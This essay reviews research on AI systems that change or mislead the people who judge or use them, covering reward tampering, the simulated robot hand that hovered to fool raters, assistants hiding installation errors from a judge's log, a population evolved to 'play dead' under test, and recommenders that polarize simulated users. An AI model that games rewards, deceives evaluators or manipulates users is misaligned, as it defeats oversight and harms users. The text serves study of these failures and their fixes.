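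The AI in this model gets a reward each round for the person's approval. Building reliance gives up some reward early for more later, so it is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the best policy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. A safety test that used only short sessions would miss this. Resetting the AI's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, but it does not undo what the advice has already changed. The model describes the best policy but not how a system would find it. An outer loop that compared advisers over 16 rounds could select for it. The model also leaves out changes in what the person wants, which research on user tampering covers.

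Generative AI adds another way to change users' preferences, because it can make new material as tastes change, while a recommender in most of these models selects from a fixed catalog. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyzes a loop in which a system's outputs shape what users like, users' preferences determine which outputs to keep, and the system retrains on the outputs kept.

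People may also resist being changed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) modeled users who become less likely to click whenever their opinions have moved too far from where they started. Their opinions changed less than those of users who clicked at a constant rate. If the recommendations and their friends' opinions stayed far enough from their original views, they eventually stopped clicking. The recommender could still reach them by influencing their friends. The model assumes that users can tell how far their opinions have moved, which may be difficult when the change is gradual.

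## Tampering with users and tampering with rewards

A recommender's users affect its score by clicking. People can also affect a system's score by judging its work, as when someone watches a robot and rates how well it did. In both cases, the system may be able to score higher by influencing people than by doing its task better.

Reward tampering means raising a score by influencing the process that computes it. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this from reward gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in that process without changing it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case of gaming from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. A program that learned from those points found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. On average it scored 20 percent more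 than human players, without having to finish the race.

### The reward function and its inputs

A reward function is the rule that turns events into a score. The intended reward function expresses what the user wants, and the implemented one is the rule the system runs on. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. A system tampers with the reward function if it influences the implemented rule or the feedback people give to train and correct that rule. It tampers with the inputs if it leaves the rule alone but feeds it misleading information.

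Their example of tampering with the reward function is a small grid puzzle. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward is

a × (diamonds in the area) + b × (rocks in the area).

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so a should be 1 and b should be −1. The puzzle initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds, but the user corrects both values if the agent visits the user's square. Two other squares switch a or b between 1 and −1 when the agent stands on them. An ordinary reinforcement learner does best by setting both values to 1 and collecting rocks as well as diamonds.

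The user in this puzzle is a source of feedback, so an agent that walks around the user to avoid a correction is also tampering. Outside the puzzle, an agent might persuade its user to give feedback that raises its reward without benefiting the user.

To illustrate tampering with inputs, Everitt and colleagues let the agent stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens, which fools a reward function that counts visible diamonds. They also imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to have arrived, and stops driving. Like the GPS receiver, a person who judges a task from a video or a written log is in effect a sensor for whether the task is done, and can be wrong.

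If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has a reason not to cover the lens, because it needs to see too. That reason disappears when they have separate views. A human judge usually has a separate view, so a system can mislead the judge without losing any information itself.

### A robot hand that appeared to grasp a ball

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots on human judgments instead of a score written by a programmer. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict these choices. It gave each clip a predicted reward r, which determined the probability that the person would prefer clip A to clip B:

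P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

For example, if the predicted rewards are 2 and 1, the person should choose the first clip 73 percent of the time. A second network, the policy, controlled the robot and learned to collect as much predicted reward as possible. The person then judged new clips of the robot's behavior, and the reward model also learned from those choices. Companies later trained chatbots on people's approval in much the same way.

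OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hover in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. Dharna and colleagues explain that the raters saw the scene from a single angle and could not easily tell how far the hand was from the object. Adding thick white lines to the scene fixed the problem by making depth easier to judge.

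The raters were both a source of feedback and a sensor. Their choices trained the reward function, and the hand corrupted those choices by giving the raters a misleading view. Under the definition Everitt and colleagues use, this is tampering with inputs if the hovering made the picture a less accurate guide to the grasp than the designers meant to allow, and gaming if it did not.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) classify the case as deception, which they define as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They point out that the AI was not explicitly aware of the person judging it, and that the deception came from how its training was set up. The case is also manipulation under the working definition. The raters formed a belief without good reason, and training selected the behavior that caused this belief because the behavior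 raised the ratings.

The policy did not need to represent the raters. The reward model was a human model in the broad sense, since it predicted people's choices, but a very limited one. In the published method, the reward model receives the robot's observations and actions and returns a number. It could learn that people liked certain hand positions without representing the camera, the raters' depth perception or their beliefs.

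The reward model also served mainly to save people's time. When the researchers taught another robot to do a backflip, a person spent less than an hour judging clips while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. If people had rated all of the hand's experience directly, training would not have needed a reward model, and a convincing hover would still have earned good ratings. Discovering the trick under a ban on predicting the raters would therefore have taken more human time, but people would still have rewarded it.

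Hovering is simple enough that the hand could have found it by chance, since training starts with random movements. OpenAI gives no figures on how often this happened or how many raters it fooled. A rater who could walk around the robot, or ask it to lift the ball, would have been much harder to mislead by accident.

Park and colleagues describe a similar result from simulated evolution, in which an automatic test was meant to eliminate variants that copied themselves too quickly. Instead, the population evolved to "play dead", slowing its copying only during the test. Selection could produce this without any variant representing what the test was for, because variants that slowed down under test conditions survived.

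### Training on what the judge sees

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze what happens when a judge sees only part of what a system does. They assume the judge forms beliefs about what happened from the visible part, and rates what happened by its expected value under those beliefs. They prove that with unlimited data, ordinary training from human comparisons favors policies that maximize this apparent value instead of the true value.

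Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. Whenever the picture looks like a grasp, the rater thinks there is a 60 percent chance it is real. A real grasp and a good hover produce the same picture, so each has an apparent value of 0.6. If the hand achieves a real grasp only one time in five, and its failures are obvious, honest attempts have an apparent value of 0.12 on average. Hovering every time has an apparent value of 0.6 and a true value of 0.

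Hovering would still rank above honest attempts if the rater were more suspicious. If the rater thinks only 10 percent of such pictures show a real grasp, the apparent values fall to 0.02 for honest attempts and 0.1 for hovering. The white lines worked because they made a hover look different from a grasp.

A judge's suspicion can discourage an assistant from hiding failures when honest success looks different from a hidden failure. In one example that Lang and colleagues simulated, an assistant installs software and can keep error messages out of the log that the judge reads. A successful installation leaves a message in the log, but a hidden failure and a skipped installation both leave none. The assistant learned to hide errors when the judge was too willing to believe that it had skipped the installation. When the judge was suspicious enough of missing messages, the assistant installed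 the software and left any errors visible.

Lang and colleagues call the first behavior deceptive inflation: a policy looks better partly because the judge overestimates it more. In a second behavior, overjustification, a policy gives up real value so that the judge will not underestimate it. A doctoral student does this by spending a whole meeting documenting last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step. Lang and colleagues prove that if training settles on a policy that is not truly the best, and would not select one that is, the policy it settles on must show at least one of these behaviors.

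They propose giving the training process an accurate model of the judge's beliefs. In four small tests where ordinary training failed, this led to the best policy in three, although they attribute one success to luck. It could not help in every case, because even a perfect model of the judge may leave it unclear what the judge wants. The behaviorist genie's whitelist would probably exclude such a detailed model of a person, even though the model made the system in these tests less likely to mislead that person.

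### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) explain how a recommender rewarded for clicks could increase its reward by changing its users, without altering its reward function.

They describe recommending as a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated decisions in reinforcement learning. The state records how recent recommendations performed, such as the number of clicks on each category in the past hour and the past day. An action recommends one or more items. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. The reward function and a discount factor complete the model.

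A recommender's records can leave out why a user clicked, as Kasirzadeh and Evans show with two imaginary students. Alice and Bob have just joined a media platform, and each has clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click if it now recommends an article on national politics.

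The next state therefore depends on something that the record does not contain. Kasirzadeh and Evans add a hidden variable, θ, for the user's interests and opinions. Recommendations can change θ, and θ affects later clicks, so their causal influence diagram contains the path

recommendation → θ → later click record → reward.

They don't object to the shorter path, which runs from a recommendation to the click record to the reward, because a recommender uses it to earn clicks by showing people what they already like. The path through θ is the one that allows an instrumental control incentive on the user.

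Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between learnable and exploited user tampering. User tampering is learnable if the recommender has an instrumental goal of changing the user at some point, which means that its recommendations can change the user and that the change can raise its expected reward. The recommender might never learn to do this. It exploits user tampering if its policy differs, in even one state, from the policy that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations could not change users.

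This comparison does not depend on what the recommender intends or represents. Researchers can make it in a simulation by switching off the recommender's effect on users, but a company cannot switch off that effect for its real users. The comparison is also broader than the working definition of manipulation. Recommending chess lessons because beginners will come to enjoy them would count as exploiting user tampering, even if the beginners had good reason to be pleased.

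### Why fixes for reward tampering do not carry over

Kasirzadeh and Evans classify user tampering as tampering with the transition function rather than the reward function. A click is worth 1 before and after the user changes, but the user's likelihood of clicking changes, and that likelihood is part of the transition function. User tampering may look like tampering with the reward function because the user's reaction decides whether a recommendation is rewarded, and according to Kasirzadeh and Evans, earlier work on reward tampering suggested classifying it that way.

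The classification matters because several fixes for reward tampering depend on where the problem lies. One fix has the agent evaluate future events with its current reward function. An agent in the grid puzzle then gains nothing by rewriting the function, because the new version does not affect its present plans. A recommender's current reward function, however, already gives 1 for every future click, including clicks from users the recommender has changed, so this fix does not discourage it from changing them.

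Other fixes let the agent learn what the user wants without letting it influence what it learns. In one, the agent treats the user's wishes as fixed but unknown and uses the user's feedback as evidence about them. In another, it works out what reward function the user would have settled on if the agent had followed a safe policy, and pursues that. Everitt and colleagues state the assumptions behind these fixes, including that the user's wishes do not directly affect what happens next in the environment.

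The assumption that a user's wishes don't affect the next state is reasonable in the grid puzzle, where a user's dislike of a rock doesn't move it. It is false in a recommender, since what users want affects what they click, and their clicks make up the next state. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that designers cannot avoid this by removing clicks from the state, because the program could then no longer learn which recommendations succeed. Recommendations can also change what users want.

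One possible fix for user tampering is to have the program build an explicit model of the user's interests and reward it for the clicks this model predicts, instead of for actual clicks. The program would then gain nothing by changing the user. But if a user became interested in politics independently of anything the program showed, a program that relied on the old model would keep recommending very little politics. To update the model safely, designers would need to separate changes the program caused from changes that would have happened anyway, which Kasirzadeh and Evans consider an unsolved problem. The fix would also require a better model of people than most recommenders have.

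### A simulated political feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard learning method would exploit user tampering when it had the opportunity. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It trains on five types of user, who start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
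|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies that user's chance of clicking left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1. In the same way, seeing a left-wing post makes a right-wing user more likely to click right-wing posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped click probabilities at 75 percent so that users would not end up clicking on everything from their own side. The rule does not affect centrists.

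The recommender uses the tabular form of Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each action in each state. The state is six counts, the number of posts shown and the number clicked from each source, with nearly two million possible combinations. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose this method over the neural-network version common in industry because it provably approaches the best policy. The experiment therefore tests whether the best policy involves tampering, and is weaker evidence of how readily a commercial system would find that policy.

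They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each type of user. With left-wing users, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts in the first quarter of the session, and the responses revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, even though these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The same pattern appeared with four types of user that were absent from its training, including one that started with a 50 percent chance of clicking left-wing posts and a 5 percent chance of clicking the others.

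Centrists mostly received the centrist posts they already preferred. They are a useful comparison because recommendations could not change their click probabilities. Kasirzadeh and Evans infer the tampering from these patterns and did not train a second policy in a world without influence, although their own definition suggests doing so. The inference is still strong, because once the program has identified a left-wing user, a long run of right-wing posts makes sense only if it increases reward later.

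The learner collected about as many clicks as a crude program that recommended posts at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had received the most clicks per post. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the learner consistently settled on tampering when a much less manipulative policy did about as well. However, the crude program also showed some opposing posts during its random phase, so it benefited from polarization by accident. Its score therefore doesn't show how many clicks a program could get without changing anyone.

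### The assumed polarization and the click record

The recommender discovered how to use polarization, but Kasirzadeh and Evans had assumed that its users could be polarized. They based this assumption on research suggesting that people who see a lot of content from the opposing side can become more polarized, and they acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified. Their model also assumes that polarized people click more on their own side's posts, that the effect never fades and that nobody leaves the site in irritation. Like the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues, the experiment provides evidence about how learning systems behave, but not about how real readers respond.

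For a strong left user, replacing the first of 30 left-wing posts with a right-wing one immediately loses 0.3 clicks. The swap increases total clicks only if it raises the user's chance of clicking each of the other 29 posts from 40 percent to just over 41 percent, a relative increase of about 2.6 percent. In a session of 300 posts, a relative increase of a quarter of 1 percent would be enough if it lasted. An effect too small for researchers to notice could therefore still be worth exploiting over a long period.

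The recommender has no explicit representation of θ, but Kasirzadeh and Evans note that recorded behavior serves as an implicit estimate of it. For example, three clicks on four left-wing posts and none on four right-wing ones are good evidence that a user leans left. The six counts are therefore a human model in the broad sense, so the experiment does not show tampering by a program that has no information about its users.

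The same simulated users can show how much the record matters. Suppose that each opposing post multiplies a user's chance of clicking posts from their own side by exactly 1.1, and that all five types are equally common. A program with no record must show everyone the same schedule. If users never changed, every 30-post schedule would average 6.6 clicks, because each source has an average click rate of 22 percent. With polarization, ten right-wing posts followed by twenty left-wing ones average 9.8 clicks. The right-wing posts get 2.2 clicks, and the left-wing posts get 7.6 because both types of left-wing user have reached the 75 percent limit by then.

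A program that knew each user's type from the start could do better by choosing the direction and length of the provocation to suit the user:

| Program | Average clicks if users cannot change | Average clicks if users polarize |
|---|---|---|
| Same schedule for everyone | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| Knows each user's type | 10.8 | 16.0 |

Knowing the users adds many clicks in both columns. But polarizing them adds about 48 percent in both rows, so under this rule changing people brings almost the same proportional gain with or without a record of them. An A/B test could discover this gain. It would need only about 42 users for each schedule to distinguish the polarizing one from thirty left-wing posts at three standard errors.

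## Attempts to remove the incentive to change people

The simulated political feed showed left-wing users posts they seldom clicked because this led to more clicks later in the session. A designer could remove this incentive by scoring each recommendation only on whether the user clicks it. The recommender would then be myopic, and giving up a click now to change a user could only lower its score.

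### Myopia and feedback loops

A myopic recommender has no instrumental control incentive on the user's later opinions, because they don't affect its score. Designers can make a recommender myopic by setting its discount factor to 0, which requires no knowledge of the users. A behaviorist genie could therefore be myopic without breaking its ban on modeling minds, but an outer loop with a longer horizon could still select programs that change people.

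Even without an incentive, a recommender can change people. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user with a level of interest μ in each of 100 items. At each step a recommender shows five items, and the user clicks on each with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−μ)).

A user with an interest of 0 in an item clicks on it half the time, and a user with an interest of 1 clicks 73 percent of the time. For about half of the items, each click raises the user's interest by a small fixed amount, and each showing without a click lowers it by the same amount. The effect is reversed for the other items. If the user's interest in an item of the first kind starts at 1 and changes by 0.01 each time, it gradually rises because the user clicks more often than not. After about 160 showings, the user clicks 88 percent of the time.

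Two of the recommenders in the simulation, Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound method, used only records of clicks. Thompson sampling stores the same two counts per item as the click-counting news program, while the upper confidence bound method also favors items it has seldom shown. A third, hypothetical recommender, the "oracle", had access to the user's exact interests and showed the five items that currently interested the user most. None of these methods takes into account how its choices will change the user, but all three quickly narrowed to five items, and so did the user's strongest interests.

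The oracle shifted the user's interests faster than the methods that relied on counts, and random recommendations shifted them slowest. A recommender that knew how strongly each item reinforced itself, and always showed the strongest, shifted them fastest. This strategy also earns the most clicks in the long run. Better knowledge of the user therefore sped up the change, but two counts per item were enough to cause it.

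This kind of shift can be the reason a myopic click counter favors an item. If two items start out equally popular, the one that raises users' interest faster will collect more clicks, so the counter will come to favor it. The counter could then meet the working definition of manipulation, provided the item wins people over without giving them a good reason.

Jiang and colleagues also proved that if a recommender keeps showing a user an item forever, the user's interest in it will at some point move arbitrarily far from where it began. The proof needs only mild conditions, namely that interest above some threshold always has some chance of rising and interest below it always has some chance of falling. Under these conditions, a recommender can slow the process but can stop it only by no longer showing the item.

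They therefore suggest exploring at random and continually adding new items, neither of which requires a model of the user. In the simulation, growing the catalog from 100 to 600 items over 10,000 steps almost stopped the shift in the user's interests under the upper confidence bound method, which always tries new items first. Thompson sampling needed five new items at every step, the same number it showed the user. Recommenders that had access to the user's interests, or to how items reinforced them, kept shifting those interests at every rate of growth tested.

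Adding a little random exploration to the oracle's choices made the user's interests shift faster, because the oracle found items that reinforced themselves more strongly. Only larger amounts of exploration slowed the shift.

These results assume that clicking on something makes people want more of it, which isn't true of someone who gets bored with a topic after ten articles. Where the assumption holds, myopia removes the reward for planning to change people but leaves the feedback loop in place.

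### Path-specific objectives

Myopia also discards later effects that a designer may want. A news site might reasonably want credit for readers who return because it served them well, but not for those who return because it made them anxious. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a score that counts some of these effects and leaves out others.

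The first step is to identify the "delicate" parts of a system's surroundings. These are both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for them, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on them can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers may be unable to rank beliefs from best to worst, or may think it unethical to try, and a system that tried to change them could do a lot of damage. A stock price can also be delicate, because the law may forbid rewarding a program for moving it.

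Removing the incentive to influence something delicate is enough for safety only if that thing is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. For instance, requiring someone to type "Delete" and a project's name before deleting the project prevents accidents but would not stop a saboteur. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while others try to sway them in many directions. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to prove something is stable.

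Their method compares each action with a default action, such as showing a random article. Let a be the action under consideration, ā the default action, and Z the delicate variables. Z_a is the value Z would have after action a, and Z_ā the value it would have after the default. U(a, Z) is the total reward, now and later, if the system takes action a while the delicate variables have the value Z. An ordinary system maximizes

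E[U(a, Z_a)],

while one with a path-specific objective maximizes

E[U(a, Z_ā)].

The system receives the reward its action would produce if the delicate variables turned out as they would have under the default and everything else responded to the action as usual.

In the earlier example, five panda posts get more clicks than five cat posts (2.0 versus 0.97) only because the first panda post changes the user's opinion of pandas. If the calculation keeps the user's opinion fixed, every panda link has only a 0.4 chance of a click and the total falls to 0.66, so the system shows cats.

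An agent with a path-specific objective does not try to keep people as they are. Farquhar and colleagues show this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can get past only by pushing them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent with a path-specific objective, which treats the person's position as delicate, evaluates the short way as if the person were still there, so it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

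Designers have to choose the default. The most principled option is to work out how the delicate variables would develop under a policy they trust. If they can't, they can use a rule for how those variables usually develop, or hold them at their present values. Holding them fixed amounts to the frozen model of a user's interests that Kasirzadeh and Evans considered as a fix for user tampering. Context swapping is a restricted version of the trusted-policy approach.

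### Why experiments are not enough

An A/B test can measure how often readers click after a week of crime stories, with whatever opinions those stories gave them. The path-specific objective depends instead on how often they would click after a week of crime stories if they had the opinions that a week of calm stories would have given them. An A/B test can't measure this because no such readers exist.

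Experiments can still supply the answer for effects that take a single step, but generally not for effects that take several, because the same intermediate event may affect the score both directly and through the delicate variables. Suppose crime stories make a reader visit more often. The extra visits lead to more clicks, which the designer wants to count. They also expose the reader to more crime stories, and the designer wants to leave out the resulting change in opinions. The calculation has to combine a reader's visits in one course of events with the opinions the same reader would have had in another, and no experiment can put one reader through both.

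A programmer can do this with simulated readers by running both courses of events with the same random numbers. With real readers, designers need further assumptions about how the two are related. They also need a causal diagram showing which variables are delicate and what affects them, a forecast of how those variables would develop under the default, and an estimate of how they affect clicks. Farquhar and colleagues add that designers must be able to observe the delicate variables at least partly, which is hard when those variables are beliefs. Designers therefore need a far more detailed model of people than two counts per article.

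The experiment used the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues, where population-based training increased the shift in readers' interests. It treated interests as delicate, meaning that recommenders should not gain by changing them, but allowed recommenders to build loyalty by giving good recommendations. The outer loop of training then ranked recommenders by how they would have performed if readers' interests had followed a default course. Over 100 runs, this slowed the drift in interests with every kind of default tested, and a default based on a trusted policy of random recommendations worked slightly better than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer.

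Readers' interests still drifted, though, because the simulation makes readers more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate recommenders caused more because they showed the same topics repeatedly. In the paper's terms, these interests were not stable. The experimenters could also read the interests directly from the simulation, which no company can do with its customers.

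### Influence without an incentive

A recommender can also keep affecting people systematically after its designers have removed the incentive to change them. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman constructed an example in *Counterfactual control incentives*, a critique of a proposal by Carey and colleagues to reward a feed for the clicks its users would have made with their original opinions.

One example is based on a patented way of selling items in mobile games. The game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon made the difference, and buys one. To discourage this, designers could score each match by what the player would have bought if the match had not changed the player's ranking of the weapons.

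This works if the opponent carries either a plain longsword or a flashier sword that is no better but costs more. A player who still considered the two swords equal would buy the cheaper one, so the matchmaker gains nothing by showing the player the expensive one.

Suppose the flashy sword is replaced with an equally flashy mace that costs $20, while the longsword costs $5. Players who lose to an opponent with a mace come to overrate maces, but they also learn how to fight with one. These two changes always occur together in the matchmaker's data, and a $20 purchase follows. The data therefore cannot show whether players buy the mace because they overrate it or because they have learned to use it.

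If the matchmaker attributes the purchase to skill, holding the ranking fixed doesn't change its predictions. It still predicts $20 from a match against a mace and $5 from a match against a longsword, so it keeps choosing the mace. Players' rankings shift as before, even though the diagram no longer has a path from them to the score.

Armstrong and Gorman attribute the problem to mutual information between the two variables, since a player's skill reveals something about their ranking and can stand in for it. More data might separate the two, but the informative cases are likely to be unusual. A single artist who buys the mace for its looks, without overrating it, could determine how the matchmaker treats everyone.

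In a comment on the post, the framework's developers agreed that a system may still influence a variable when there is no control incentive on it. They said the concept captures a system's instrumental goals, and they added "instrumental" to its name to distinguish those goals from side effects. Armstrong thought this understated the danger, because a system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

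Carey and colleagues had themselves warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy. They suggested training the click predictor on users who had each seen only one post, so that its predictions would not include the effects of changed opinions. A reader commenting on the critique pointed out that this would leave a company with much less data. Everitt and colleagues still list a full understanding of proxies as future work.

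The reply is right about what the concept measures, but it makes no difference to the players whether the change in their rankings helped bring about the sale or just regularly accompanied it. Carey later defined a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers a system's tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence helps its score or is only a side effect.

A system can influence a variable only if a path in the diagram leads from its decision to that variable, whether or not the path continues to the score. If there is no such path, designers can rule out an impact incentive. But a news program will always have a path from articles to opinions, because what people read affects what they think. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who is most interested in content that also happens to radicalize them. A program could choose this content purely for its interest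 and radicalize the user just as reliably as one optimized to do so.

### Measuring and penalizing the shift

Another approach is to measure how much a recommender changes people, whatever the reason, and penalize it for the change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to do this before a recommender goes into use.

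The method starts with records of the lists of items a company has shown people and the items those people chose. A neural network learns to estimate a person's current preferences from that history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the designers must supply a rule for how preferences lead to choices. They then train the network so that its estimates, put through this rule, predict the choices people made. Under the rule used in the experiment, people are more likely to choose items that suit them better, but their choices are partly random.

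The trained network can then simulate a new recommender's effect. The network estimates a person's preferences, the new recommender offers a list, and the choice rule produces a simulated choice. The program adds this choice to the history and repeats the process, so the estimated preferences can change from step to step.

To judge how a recommender changes people's preferences, Carroll and colleagues need an account of how those preferences would have changed anyway. Ideally, they would know how someone's preferences develop when the person has access to all the available content and can take it all in. They approximate this "natural" development by simulating a recommender that chooses content at random. They also use a cruder baseline, the person's initial preferences.

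As with embeddings, they represent an item x and a person's preferences u as lists of numbers, and multiply the lists together to get the item's value to that person, written x·u. The distance between the preferences under a recommender and those under a baseline is

D = Σ E[x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t^base],

where the sum runs over time steps t, x_t is the item the person chose, u_t the preferences the person has under the recommender, and u_t^base those the person would have had under the baseline. If someone picks a video that is worth 0.9 to them now but would have been worth only 0.2 under their natural preferences, the choice adds 0.7. A large distance means that people like what they get mainly because the recommender has changed what they like.

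The penalized recommender chooses items to maximize the sum of their values under current, initial and natural preferences. The table shows the results with simulated users. Unlike the myopic recommender, the long-horizon ones count later engagement. Totals may differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
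|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender scored 35 percent worse on the total than the myopic one, which scored 40 percent worse than the penalized one. The long-horizon recommender did best on current preferences alone, which is roughly what a company measures as engagement. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube, Meta and others have improved their results with long-horizon methods, so a company might be reluctant to give them up.

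The penalized recommender's high total is unsurprising, since it learned to maximize that total. The changes in users' preferences are more informative. The ordinary long-horizon recommender gathered preferences in one small region, where people chose more predictably and were easier to engage. The myopic recommender pushed preferences the same way, but less strongly. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

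The experimenters designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would gain by changing people. The simulated users also tend to adopt preferences that suit what they expect the recommender to offer. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can detect and reduce manipulation, but provides no evidence of how common manipulation is.

The choice of baseline is harder to defend. Random recommendations also change people, as they did in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, and it is not obvious that those changes should count as natural. A person who learned to love chess from well-chosen lessons would be far from the random baseline, so the method would penalize the lessons. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will sometimes penalize harmless recommenders, because they prefer caution about changes they cannot evaluate.

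### Using a model of people to protect them

To tell whether a system is changing someone, its makers have to compare that person with who they would otherwise have been. This usually requires a representation of what the person wants or believes. A path-specific objective requires a forecast of people's opinions under a default, and the penalty requires an estimate of their preferences at every step. Yudkowsky's whitelist would probably exclude both.

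A behaviorist genie could still use the simpler remedies of being myopic, exploring at random or continually adding new options. In the mace example, a reader's comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* suggests picking opponents with a random number generator, which removes any chance of steering players but also any benefit from choosing a suitable match. These remedies can reduce a genie's influence without a model of humans, but they do not let it detect whether people are changing anyway.

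Developers could get around the ban on human models by keeping the model outside the genie, where the genie can't access it. They might use the model to test the genie before release or to calculate its score during training. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers can sometimes calculate a path-specific objective from information the system lacks. The genie would then comply with the ban, but its behavior would still depend on a model of people.

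Results from Carroll and colleagues suggest that a learned user model could help a great deal. They trained a penalized recommender entirely on choices simulated by their learned model, then tested it on the simulation's "real" users. It scored 15.52, close to the 16.05 scored by a penalized recommender trained directly on those users.

The same user model was equally useful for changing people. A long-horizon recommender trained on it without the penalty scored only 3.36 with the "real" users, while the user model's estimate was 7.17, more than twice as high. The recommender trained directly on the "real" users scored 6.33. The user model still ranked the penalized recommender higher, but a developer who relied on its estimate for the unpenalized one would have greatly underestimated the harm.

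## Evidence from recommender systems and chatbots in use

Stuart Russell thinks real feeds have changed their users much as the simulated recommenders did, by making them more predictable, which makes it easier to show them things they will click on. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so a program rewarded for clicks would get more of them by pushing people toward extremes.

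The hypothesis depends on four claims: feeds change what people see, what people see changes what they think or want, that change raises the program's score, and the company's training or testing favored the program because of that gain. Most studies test only one or two of these claims. A feed could fill up with angry posts without changing anyone's mind, or change minds without earning extra clicks. Even if changing minds did earn extra clicks, those clicks might have played no part in the company's choice of program.

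### What feeds show people

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking program had picked for each of 806 users, along with the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order. They judged the people who wrote the ranked posts to be angrier than those who wrote the newest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and found the ranked posts more hostile toward political opponents, by 0.24. Researchers often call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.5 medium.

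Readers also felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked posts. They reported this feeling as they rated each post, and Milli and colleagues caution that it may not last. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ranking changes what people see and some evidence that it causes a passing reaction, but it is not evidence of a lasting change in opinion.

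Participants placed less value on the political posts picked by Twitter's ranking program than on those in the chronological list. Yet Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking program. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked posts to make readers happier and less angry, since companies test for whatever brings users back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but their anger increased more.

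Asking people what they want to see would not entirely solve the problem. When the researchers reordered the posts by participants' stated preferences, hostility fell, but mainly because posts from the other side had disappeared. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before.

A later experiment used Bluesky, a social network where researchers can run their own ranking programs. Northwestern University (2026) describes three feeds: one ranked by predicted engagement, one in chronological order, and one that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. The team analyzed about 20 million posts over two months around the 2024 US presidential election, and the trade publication MediaCat reports 2,000 participants. According to Northwestern University, the engagement feed contained about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological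 one before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. It also made users worse at judging social norms, which affects what they believe about each other but need not change their politics.

Results from YouTube suggest the opposite. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested whether recommendations lead people to more partisan videos than they would choose themselves. They selected 125 real viewing histories, about three quarters from people who watched far-right channels. Four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos of each history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top suggestion in the sidebar.

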